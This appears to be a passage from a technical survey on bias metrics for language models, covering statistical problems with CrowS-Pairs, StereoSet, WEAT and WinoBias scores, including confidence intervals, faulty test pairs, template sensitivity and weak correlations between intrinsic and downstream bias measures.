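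### Models that predict only the next word

GPT-2, Llama and most current language models predict each token from the tokens before it, and cannot use the rest of the sentence to fill a gap. Nangia and colleagues left such models out because they knew of no tractable way to calculate the probability of the shared words given the group words. *MASCRDM* (2026) scores CrowS-Pairs by adding up the log probabilities of all tokens, including the group words:

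score(S) = Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This brings back the frequency problem. If "Men" is twice as likely as "Women" to open a sentence, the men's version gains log 2 ≈ 0.69. That exceeds the 0.55 by which the shared words favoured the women's version in the example above, so the men's version would score higher.

Dropping the group word's own term solves only part of the problem, because the probabilities of the words before it cannot depend on it. In the astrophysicist pair, "female" or "male" comes just before the final word, so the earlier words about the discovery contribute nothing and the comparison rests on the probability of "astrophysicist".

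For GPT-2, Nadeem and colleagues averaged the log probability per token so that options with more tokens wouldn't score lower just because of their length. The average still covers the whole sentence, so a common attribute word has an advantage over a rare one.

### The missing interval

Neither dataset paper gives a confidence interval for its scores, although the CrowS-Pairs score is a simple proportion. Near 50%, the textbook 95% interval for n pairs extends

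1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98 / √n

on either side. For all 1,508 pairs that is 2.5 percentage points, and for the 60 pairs about disability it is 12.7. The intervals below come from the published scores and pair counts.

| Category | Pairs | BERT score | 95% interval | ALBERT score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,508 | 60.5 | 58–63 | 67.0 | 65–69 |
| Race | 516 | 58.1 | 54–62 | 64.3 | 60–68 |
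| Gender | 262 | 58.0 | 52–64 | 64.9 | 59–71 |
| Religion | 105 | 71.4 | 63–80 | 75.2 | 67–83 |
| Age | 87 | 55.2 | 45–66 | 70.1 | 60–80 |
| Disability | 60 | 61.7 | 49–74 | 81.7 | 72–91 |

Nangia and colleagues conclude that all three models substantially favour stereotypes in every category. The intervals support this for RoBERTa and ALBERT. BERT's intervals for age and disability include 50, so its true scores in those categories could be neutral. BERT scores higher for disability than for race, but this is not evidence of a real difference between the categories.

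Some studies use far fewer pairs. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) evaluated models on samples of 40 pairs, drawn with three random seeds, after finding an average correlation above 75% with results on the full dataset. One sample of 40 has an interval of ±15 points. Averaging three non-overlapping samples narrows it to about ±9, which is still too wide to detect most improvements from debiasing.

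Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because the pairs they agree on cancel out. Suppose debiasing switches 18 of the 262 gender pairs away from the stereotype and 10 towards it. The score falls by a net 8 pairs, or 3.1 percentage points. The standard error is about √(18 + 10) = 5.3 pairs, so the 95% interval for the fall is 3.1 ± 4.0 points, and the improvement could be due to chance.

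All these intervals treat the pairs as independent draws from a larger pool of stereotypes. However, at most 362 crowdworkers wrote the pairs, an average of at least four each, and the name Jamal, which appeared in their instructions, occurs 17 times. This repetition makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger than the intervals indicate.

StereoSet needs its own interval because its overall score averages over target terms such as "mother" or "software developer". The sampling unit is therefore the term, and the religion category has only 12. Chance also lowers ICAT, which falls whether SS lands above or below 50. On 60 examples, the SS of a perfect model with no true preference would differ from 50 by about 5 points on average, which gives a mean ICAT of about 90 instead of 100.

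### Why the count discards the size of a preference

CrowS-Pairs counts a pair as favouring the stereotype whenever the stereotypical sentence has the higher sum, whether the difference is 0.001 or 5. Suppose a model favours the stereotypical sentence by 0.01 in 60% of pairs and the other sentence by 2 in the remaining 40%. Its CrowS-Pairs score is 60%, but its average preference is 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.79, which is against the stereotypes.

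Discarding the size of each preference also wastes data. If preferences follow a normal distribution, a count needs about 57% more pairs than an average to detect the same small shift. However, a few odd sentences with enormous differences can dominate the average. For RoBERTa's base model on the gender pairs, Pikuliak and colleagues found an average preference of only 0.045 for the stereotype, with a p-value of 0.28.

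Nangia and colleagues measured the size of the preference separately, as one minus the ratio of the two sums. ALBERT had the widest spread of values, and all three models had larger values when they favored the stereotypical sentence. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports the absolute difference between the two scores alongside the percentage. This difference shows how sensitive a model is to the group words, but not whether it prefers stereotypes.

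### Faulty pairs

Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues audited both datasets in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). Pikuliak and colleagues report that the audit found only 3% of CrowS-Pairs examples admissible and problems in as many as 94% of StereoSet examples. Many more examples had passed an earlier check by Nangia and colleagues, who showed crowdworkers 100 examples from each dataset; 80 from CrowS-Pairs and 62 from StereoSet passed. The crowdworkers mainly judged whether one sentence was more stereotyped than the other, while the audit also covered problems in how the examples define and measure a stereotype.

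Some examples in the CrowS-Pairs paper have visible faults. One pair compares people "from the Middle East" with people "from the Canada", and the grammatical error could lower the probability of the surrounding words. A disability pair contrasts mentally ill people with white people, which mixes disability with race. Nangia and colleagues themselves found 23 pairs in which other wording changes along with the group, such as "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters".

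A narrow interval doesn't correct for faulty pairs. If 3% of the 1,508 pairs are sound, that is about 45 pairs. Even if BERT chose the stereotype in all 45, they would raise the overall score only 1.5 points above 50, so at least 9 of its 10.5 excess points would come from faulty pairs. Adding ten thousand pairs of the same quality would narrow the interval to less than ±1 point, but the score would still come mostly from faulty pairs. The 45 sound pairs alone would give an interval of about ±15 points.

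Névéol and colleagues published a revised CrowS-Pairs in 2022 that tries to correct the faulty examples, and *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* uses it because of the original's known limitations. Better sentences may not be enough to fix these benchmarks. When Pikuliak and colleagues removed 103 of 250 gender examples from StereoSet because they weren't really about gender, RoBERTa's stereotype score fell only from 71% to 68%.

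### The missing control sentences

Pikuliak and colleagues argue that both methods would be unsound even with perfect sentences, because neither checks what the model does when the stereotype is absent. They swapped the gender in each StereoSet example and scored it again. RoBERTa preferred the supposedly stereotyped word in 71% of cases before the swap and 64% after it, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. In 39% of the examples that had counted as stereotyped, the swap strengthened the preference.

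Word frequency explains part of the preference for stereotyped words. If "lazy" is more common than "diligent", a model may prefer it for any group. The preference correlated with the words' relative frequency in Google's book corpus, at 0.41 for gender and 0.28 for professions.

A CrowS-Pairs score can also reflect a preference for sentences about one group, regardless of content. The dataset's own figures allow a rough check. In 218 of the pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group violates a stereotype, so the sentence about the advantaged group counts as the stereotyped one. RoBERTa scored 66.3% on the ordinary pairs but only 51.4% on these. If preferences for stereotypes and for disadvantaged groups simply add up, the first accounts for 8.9 points of the ordinary-pair score above 50% and the second for 7.5, each ±3.6 points. Nearly half of RoBERTa's apparent bias on the ordinary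 pairs would then come from the group preference.

To correct for both problems, Pikuliak and colleagues use four sentences, such as "Women are weak", "Women are strong", "Men are weak" and "Men are strong":

f = [log P(weak | women) − log P(strong | women)] − [log P(weak | men) − log P(strong | men)]

This is a difference of differences, as in WEAT, and it gives a much narrower interval. On the filtered gender examples, the average preference was 0.73 ± 0.26 for the original group and 0.51 ± 0.26 for the control group. Those intervals overlap heavily, but most of the noise is common to both groups and cancels in the subtraction, leaving f = 0.22 ± 0.08. This is evidence of gender bias in RoBERTa, though f and the original StereoSet score agreed on the direction of the bias in only 56% of examples.

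The four-sentence score also has limits. On a new set of 142 Slovak examples about competence, f was 0.035 ± 0.04, and changing the verbs from present to past tense often reversed the results for individual examples.

### Rewording the sentence

*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) applied the log probability bias score to RoBERTa with small changes to one template.

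| Template | Positive traits with a male association | Negative traits with a male association |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is [trait]" (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "___ was [trait]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "___ can be described as [trait]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

With Kurita and colleagues' 234 positive traits, the binomial interval around 21.7% would run from about 16% to 27%. Both rewordings in the table lie far outside it, because the interval accounts only for the choice of traits. The four rewordings had a standard deviation of 34.5 points for positive traits, so if the template is the sampling unit, the 95% interval around their average is about ±55 points, practically the whole scale. Four templates are too few to tell whether RoBERTa associates traits with men or with women.

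Application tests are also sensitive to wording. In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the model favoured men, favoured women or showed no significant difference.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues tested whether such changes affect the ranking of models in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022). They rebuilt two task benchmarks: WinoGender, on pronoun resolution, and BiasNLI, which tests whether a model draws gendered conclusions from sentences about occupations. Negating the verbs in BiasNLI, so that a doctor "did not buy" something, cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and switched its rank with RoBERTa's. Adding a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" to WinoGender sentences made a model that had looked less biased than another look more biased.

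They also recalculated BiasNLI 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its occupation list, and the scores of three models overlapped considerably. This resampling takes little compute and shows whether a ranking depends on a few occupations, but every sample keeps the original wording, so a benchmark also needs reworded versions.

### Results on current models

Studies still apply the older scores to newer models, sometimes with changes that make the numbers hard to compare. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) calculates ICAT for Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) instead asks the model which of the three StereoSet options it prefers, so the metric depends on the model's answers and is no longer based on likelihoods. The paper defines LMS as the share of answers that are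 not the unrelated option, so random choice among the three would score about 67 instead of 50.

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, tested nine open-weight model versions, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, on a newer set of stereotypes called BiasShades. They kept only sentences that name the group first, which suits next-word models, and took the average log probability per token of the words after it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the values were:

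| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

A single pair would suggest that the model links girls with being good at math or with being bad at it, depending on the ending. Subtracting one difference from the other gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15, a slight association of boys with being good at math. Across models and languages, the two endings gave contradictory results for 17% to 30% of stereotypes.

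To average over many stereotypes, Stepanova and colleagues prefer mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group helps predict which of the two endings follows. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit and is about 0.001 bits for the math example. Because it cannot be negative, associations in opposite directions no longer cancel out in the average, but chance differences don't cancel out either. Among stereotypes common to all four languages, the choice of model explained only 4.4% of the variation in this score, while the type of stereotype explained 10.4%.

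They also generated about ten paraphrases of each stereotype and split them randomly into halves. The strengths calculated from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.62. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, converts this to a correlation of about 0.24 between single wordings. One sentence per stereotype is therefore a poor guide to which stereotypes a model has learned most strongly, although an average over hundreds of stereotypes would be steadier.

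## Do the scores predict bias in applications?

An intrinsic score requires only a model and a list of words or sentences. An extrinsic score also requires a working application and test data labeled with the group each example concerns, so many researchers skip it. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reviewed 36 papers on gender bias, most of them about reducing it, and found that a third reported only intrinsic scores. Those results matter to users only if a model with a lower intrinsic score also treats groups more equally in an application.

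Researchers test this by scoring many models with both intrinsic and extrinsic metrics and calculating a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's correlation compares only the rankings.

### Pushing embeddings towards and away from bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, but knew of none that had checked whether lowering WEAT reduces bias in applications. They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. They altered the embeddings from each method in two ways to vary the amount of bias.

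Dataset balancing alters the text before training. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and deleting sentences like "She was a talented analyst" strengthens it. The deletions removed less than 5% of the text. Attract-Repel alters the word vectors after training. It moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to reduce bias, and does the opposite to increase it.

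For every English version, they computed WEAT effect sizes for career against family, mathematics against arts, and science against arts. They then trained an application on the same vectors and measured its gaps in recall and precision. The English applications were pronoun resolution (coreference), tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detection, tested on 10,000 tweets they had labelled as targeting men, women or neither. The Spanish application detected hate speech against women and against migrants. The paper's appendix defines "predictive parity" as equal false positive rates, but the experiment compared precision, as the standard definition does.

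| Task | Correlation with WEAT, word2vec | Correlation with WEAT, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, with dataset balancing only |

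In English hate speech detection, two opposite trends between WEAT and the recall gap cancelled out. The gap rose with WEAT when Attract-Repel changed the vectors, but fell as WEAT rose when dataset balancing changed the text. A developer who lowered WEAT could therefore have narrowed or widened the gap, depending on the method.

The choice of embedding also affected bias before the embeddings were altered. With fastText vectors, the English hate speech classifier was 10 points more precise on tweets targeting men than on those targeting women, while with word2vec vectors it was 4 points less precise on tweets targeting men.

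The Spanish results are weaker evidence because they rest on fewer data points. An existing translation of WEAT used nouns such as *ciencia*, *geometría*, *escultura* and *novela*, nearly all grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore wrote new lists with both forms of each word, but this left them with only one WEAT test per type of bias. They think the positive correlation for migrants is probably noise.

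The main results contain 32 correlations, one for each combination of task, word list, embedding method and gap. At the usual 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance even if no scores were related. The word2vec result for coreference is harder to dismiss as chance because it appeared for both gaps, in the task most similar to WEAT. But a measure that works for one embedding method on one task isn't a general measure of progress, and the paper advises against using WEAT as one.

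### Matching the stereotype

WEAT's word lists and WinoBias concern different stereotypes. One WEAT test measures whether mathematics is closer to male words than the arts are, while WinoBias tests whether a system associates physicians with men and secretaries with women. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiment with WEAT lists drawn from the test data themselves. For WinoBias, they used its occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words that were unusually common in hateful tweets, in harmless ones, and in tweets about or by each group. They created 45 versions of the embeddings, more than twice as many as in the original study.

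| Words used for WEAT | WinoBias gaps | Gender gaps in hate speech detection | Racial gaps in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

These are Spearman correlations across both embedding methods and gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall. With matched words, fastText did as well as word2vec on WinoBias, so fastText's use of word fragments cannot explain the earlier failure. With the original lists, even word2vec showed no correlation on WinoBias, so the one clear positive result of the first experiment did not recur.

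However, the reanalysis changed two things at once. In the matched condition, Katô and Miyao also used WinoBias's occupations, plus similar words, to push the embeddings towards or away from bias. This moved the occupations closer to or further from gendered pronouns, which affects both scores. The high correlations show that WEAT can track a deliberate change to one stereotype, but they are weaker evidence that it would correctly rank unmanipulated embeddings.

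Two highly correlated scores can also reach zero at different points. When the matched WEAT score was 0, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1, so a developer who stopped there would have left that gap in place.

For hate speech, the expected direction of the correlation depends on which gap the researchers measure. If an embedding places words typical of African-American English close to hateful words, the classifier will flag more tweets in that dialect. More of the flagged tweets will be harmless, so precision falls for this group, but the classifier will also miss fewer hateful ones, so recall rises. F1 may hardly change. The measured correlations were too small to confirm even this pattern. Katô and Miyao suggest that the task is the cause, because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. In WinoBias, by contrast, a system chooses which of two jobs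 goes with a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT compares.

### What 19 models can rule out

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 existing models from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, without altering the models' bias first. The intrinsic scores were CEAT, a version of the log probability bias score, and StereoSet's stereotype score. The extrinsic scores included false positive rates in toxicity detection, and the toxicity and sentiment of generated text.

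The 24 correlations of CEAT and the log probability score with toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. None of the StereoSet correlations was significant. Each score was the variance between groups, which doesn't show which group the model treats worse, so two metrics could correlate perfectly even if they showed bias against different groups.

Cao and colleagues then removed several mismatches. They replaced CEAT's standard lists of pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words picked from online comments. Of the nine correlations with toxicity metrics, eight rose and one stayed the same. The largest increase, from 0.21 to 0.91, was for gender and the toxicity of generated text. When they restricted the racial comparison to groups that both datasets cover, the correlation between StereoSet and a classifier's rating of how respectfully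 generated text portrays a group rose from −0.08 to 0.19. Many of the corrected correlations were still not significant.

A confidence interval shows how much these results can tell. The sampling distribution of r is skewed because r cannot exceed 1, so statisticians first apply Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For 19 models the standard error is 1/√16 = 0.25. If the observed correlation is 0, then z is also 0, and its 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49 on either side. The inverse formula, r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1), converts this to an interval from −0.45 to 0.45. The same calculation gives these intervals for other numbers of models:

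| Models | 95% interval when the observed correlation is 0 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 8 | −0.70 to 0.70 |
| 12 | −0.57 to 0.57 |
| 19 | −0.45 to 0.45 |
| 45 | −0.29 to 0.29 |
| 97 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 19 models would find a significant result only about 40% of the time. Failing to find a correlation is therefore weak evidence that two scores are unrelated. It is better evidence against substituting one for the other, since even at a correlation of 0.45, the intrinsic score would account for only 20% of the variance in the extrinsic score.

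Seven of the 19 models were unsuitable for generating text, so the correlations with generated text cover only 12. The interval for the correlation of 0.91 runs from 0.70 to 0.97, which leaves little doubt that the relationship is strong in that sample. All these intervals assume that the models are independent draws from a larger population. But four of the 19 were versions of ALBERT and five were versions of GPT-2. Versions of the same model probably resemble each other, so the true intervals should be wider.

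*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared intrinsic scores with gender gaps in an occupation classifier, using only five models. Some intrinsic scores correlated strongly with the gaps, including a variant of WEAT that uses a word's own vector within a sentence. CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 in either direction for its interval to exclude zero. Most of the correlations were negative, which Delobelle and colleagues expected because the classifier's score rises with bias. But a CrowS-Pairs score also rises with stereotyping, so a negative correlation for that metric would mean that models with more bias on one measure tend to have less on the other.

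### Noise pulls correlations towards zero

Fisher's interval accounts for the limited number of models but not for errors in each model's score. Delobelle and colleagues showed how large these errors can be. They measured gender bias in 20 random sets of ten occupations, using different sentence templates. Two good measures should rank the sets in the same order. When they used BERT's vector for the whole sentence, the rankings from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation. The rankings were more consistent when they used the vector of the word itself.

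Errors like these weaken a correlation in a predictable way. Suppose an observed score is the model's true score plus random noise. The noise makes scores vary more, but it doesn't make the two kinds of score rise and fall together. Pearson's r divides the shared variation by the total variation, so it shrinks:

observed r = true r × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

Here Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of each score's variance that comes from real differences between models. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.30 = 0.44. For 19 models, the interval around 0.44 runs from −0.02 to 0.75, so a true correlation as strong as 0.8 would typically just miss significance.

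Adding more models doesn't remove this error, because it is a statistical bias. It only narrows the interval around the wrong value, 0.44. Repeated measurements do help, because averaging over several templates or training runs raises the reliability, and researchers can use the repeats to estimate the reliability and correct for it. The error is largest when the models studied have similar amounts of bias, since the same noise then makes up a larger share of the variance. One advantage of deliberately pushing embeddings towards and away from bias is that the models then differ more.

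The formula assumes that errors in the two scores are independent. An error that shifts every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, but one that affects both scores of the same model can raise it. Two metrics that use the same test sentences may therefore correlate partly because the peculiarities of those sentences affect both scores.

### Bias in Bios and the choice of test data

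Bias in Bios, which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a common test of bias in occupation classifiers. It contains about 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations. A model predicts each person's occupation from the biography, and researchers compare how often it is right for women and for men.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* used it to compare extrinsic gaps with two intrinsic metrics, CEAT and compression. To measure compression, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the model's internal representations. Compression is higher when the probe learns faster, which means that information about gender is more accessible. The study fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original biographies and on three modified versions, with ten random seeds for each. Compression differed significantly between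 some of the resulting models, but their CEAT scores did not.

Compression agreed fairly well with one extrinsic metric, the sufficiency gap, which compares how often a predicted occupation is correct for each gender. The squared correlation, r², was 0.567. It fell to 0.025 when Orgad and Belinkov kept the same task but measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changed how RoBERTa represents biographies, and sentences from another source don't reveal the change. Another is that using the same biographies for both scores inflated the first correlation. Measuring compression on one half of the biographies and the gaps on the other half would help distinguish these explanations. An interval that treats every training run as independent would also be too narrow, because the runs come from only four training methods, and repeating a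 method with new seeds provides little evidence about how a fifth method would behave.

The make-up of the test data can reverse an extrinsic result. Orgad and Belinkov calculated the precision gap for each occupation and correlated it with the percentage of women in that occupation. On the original test set, the correlation was 0.71. After they removed biographies from the test set so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation for the same classifier was −0.89.

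An invented example shows how this can happen. A classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses. The test set also has 5,000 women and 5,000 men in other jobs, and the classifier mistakes 2% of these women and 1% of these men for nurses. Only the number of nurses changes between the rows.

| Nurses in the test set | Precision for women | Precision for men | Precision gap | Recall gap |
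|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 810 / (810 + 100) = 0.89 | 80 / (80 + 50) = 0.62 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| 100 women, 100 men | 90 / (90 + 100) = 0.47 | 80 / (80 + 50) = 0.62 | −0.14 | +0.10 |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both rows. Removing most of the female nurses leaves fewer correct predictions for women, but the 100 women the classifier wrongly labels as nurses remain, so precision for women falls. An intrinsic metric that predicted the precision gap on one test set would predict it in the wrong direction on the other. Recall doesn't depend on how many nurses there are, and in the real experiment the corresponding correlation for recall fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

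Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets because balancing separates the model's behaviour from the composition of the data. But if 90% of the nurses who use a recruitment site are women, the unbalanced set gives a better estimate of the precision gap on that site.

### Debiasing that hides information

A model can look unbiased on its task and still contain the information that produced the bias. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* tested this by training a new final layer, the part that turns internal representations into a predicted occupation. The table shows the correlation across occupations between recall gap and percentage of women, before and after this retraining.

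| Training biographies | Compression | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of women and men, by removing some | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers, by repeating some | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing the data by removing biographies appeared to be the most effective method, but most of the stereotyped pattern returned when the final layer was replaced with a newly trained one. Compression, the intrinsic score, had barely fallen even though the extrinsic scores had improved, and this disagreement was a warning that information about gender remained easy to use. The sufficiency gap stayed low after retraining, though, so by that measure the debiasing was not superficial.

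A model with high compression does not always use gender. RoBERTa before fine-tuning had a compression of 10.12, the highest in the experiment, because its representations hold a lot of information that an occupation classifier may ignore. A probe measures what a classifier could extract, so measuring what this classifier did requires a different metric, the gap in recall.

### Fine-tuning can overwrite bias or bring it back

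Fine-tuning is a second source of bias, which a score taken beforehand cannot include. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the original bias survives fine-tuning. They altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, then measured the gaps for each occupation in Bias in Bios and for 50 identity terms in a toxicity classifier.

In their most drastic alteration, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, so that the model learned only from the biographies. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the ordinary model. Yet the two models' gaps correlated at 0.93 across occupations. A debiasing method that changed the pronoun associations before fine-tuning also had little effect. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier correctly identified surgeons who used "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons who used "she".

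In the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic scores did correlate, at 0.43 across the 28 occupations (Fisher's interval about 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.59 across the 50 identity terms (about 0.37 to 0.75). These correlations compare the gaps for different occupations or terms within one model, so they cannot show whether intrinsic scores could be used to identify the fairer of two models.

Most of the relationship came from stereotypes common to both sets of training data. In a regression that included both sources, a 10% increase in an occupation's share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's recall to men's. Reducing the pronoun association before fine-tuning by as much as debiasing did for "nurse", a large reduction, was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

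Cleaning the fine-tuning data was not enough either. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of the identity terms from the comments used to train the toxicity classifier. Without pre-training, the new pattern of false positives had no clear relation to the original (correlation 0.09), but with pre-training the two patterns were still closely correlated (0.93). The pre-trained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because of how people had used it in RoBERTa's pre-training text.

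Balancing the biographies had almost no effect in this study, but a large, partly temporary effect in the one above. The results may differ because Steed and colleagues first removed pronouns from all the biographies. Their classifier had to rely on subtler signs of gender, which may be harder to neutralise by changing the number of examples.

Debiasing before fine-tuning may still work when it changes more than the embeddings. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce its bias, then fine-tuned it again for other tasks. Steed and colleagues describe this work as evidence that an intermediate step can reduce later bias.

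### Agreement between metrics in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies find that metrics of the same kind can disagree too. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) ranked language models with several widely used methods and got different rankings. *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics on eight models and nine collections of text. HONEST, which looks for hurtful words in sentence completions, was independent of the toxicity metrics, although all of them score generated text. StereoSet's test did not correlate with another probability-based metric. DeepSeek's models reversed the bias rankings that most other models produced.

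An intrinsic metric cannot predict two extrinsic metrics well if those two are unrelated. Some of their apparent independence may be noise, because a simple correlation across eight models has an interval of ±0.70 around zero. Using nine collections of text makes each model's score steadier, but the sample is still eight models.

Agreement is easier to find when all the scores come from the same stage of training. *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, Hosseinpour's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Huddersfield, compared seven models before and after fine-tuning for toxicity detection. The strong correlations it reports are between scores taken after fine-tuning. In one, a CEAT score correlated with the gap in false positive rates between comments that mention men and comments that mention women. In others, that gap correlated with differences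 in how well the classifier ranked harmless comments below toxic ones. Those last two measures come from the same classifier's outputs on the same task, so some agreement between them is almost inevitable. With seven models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and a study that compares many metrics will find some large values by chance.

The most favourable recent result is for BiasLens, an intrinsic metric that Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, designed for current types of model. It represents a concept such as "doctor" by the change in the model's internal state when researchers push that state towards the concept. The bias score is the absolute difference between two cosines, such as doctor with male and doctor with female. The paper's summary reports a Spearman correlation above 0.85 with established metrics, but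 the full results vary widely:

| Model | F1 gap | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The average correlation is 0.87 for the F1 gap and 0.43 for the whole table. Each correlation compares the rankings of only six concepts, so one of zero would have a confidence interval of roughly ±0.81. The concepts are topics in restaurant and film reviews, such as food and service, and the bias is a link between a topic and positive or negative sentiment. These correlations therefore don't test whether BiasLens predicts how a model treats social groups. For gender and occupations, the paper reports correlations of 0.42 to 0.79 between BiasLens and the sentence version of WEAT, which is another intrinsic metric.

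For Llama, the F1 gap had a correlation of −0.83 with individual fairness, which measures how much a prediction changes when only the wording of the sentiment changes, so no intrinsic score could have had a high positive correlation with both measures.

Tests that instruct a model directly avoid one cause of disagreement, because the model isn't fine-tuned for a specific task between the two measurements. Rowe (2026), in *Do Intrinsic Bias Metrics Correlate with Downstream Performance?*, has begun such a comparison for machine translation. When asked to translate into Spanish, a small European model used the masculine *bueno* for "I am good at leading" and the feminine *buena* for "I am good at housework".

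## WinoBias and the sample size a gap between groups needs

The WinoBias gap is an estimate from a limited set of sentences, yet comparisons of intrinsic and extrinsic metrics often treat it as the outcome to predict.

### The test and its results

In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built WinoBias from 40 occupations. They used US labour statistics for the share of women in each, which ranges from 2% of carpenters to 95% of secretaries. Every sentence mentions two occupations and has a gendered pronoun that refers to one of them. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender that dominates that occupation, and anti-stereotypical if it does not.

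The 3,160 sentences follow two templates. Type 1 sentences, like the earlier one about the nurse and the screaming farmer, require knowledge of the situation. In type 2 sentences, grammar also helps. In "The farmer met the nurse and then thanked her for the advice", "her" must refer to the nurse, because the pronoun would be "herself" if it referred to the farmer.

Zhao and colleagues tested three systems. The scores below are F1 rather than accuracy and come from the half of the sentences reserved for the final test.

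| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Gap | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| Feature-based | 62.9 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 68.5 | 57.8 | 10.7 |
| Rule-based | 72.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 47.8 | 26.6 | 21.2 |

On the other half of the sentences, the feature-based system had a type 1 gap of 10.6 instead of 4.6. Chance can easily explain this 6-point difference. With about 395 sentences in each condition, each gap has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, and the difference between two such gaps has a standard error of 4.9 points.

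Zhao and colleagues then retrained the neural system with debiased embeddings and extra gender-swapped text. Its type 1 gap fell to 2.1 points and was no longer significant, and they concluded that the method had eliminated the bias. Treating F1 like accuracy gives a rough 95% interval of −4.7 to 8.9 points for the remaining gap, so the true gap could still have been 5 points. They do warn that passing WinoBias does not prove a system unbiased.

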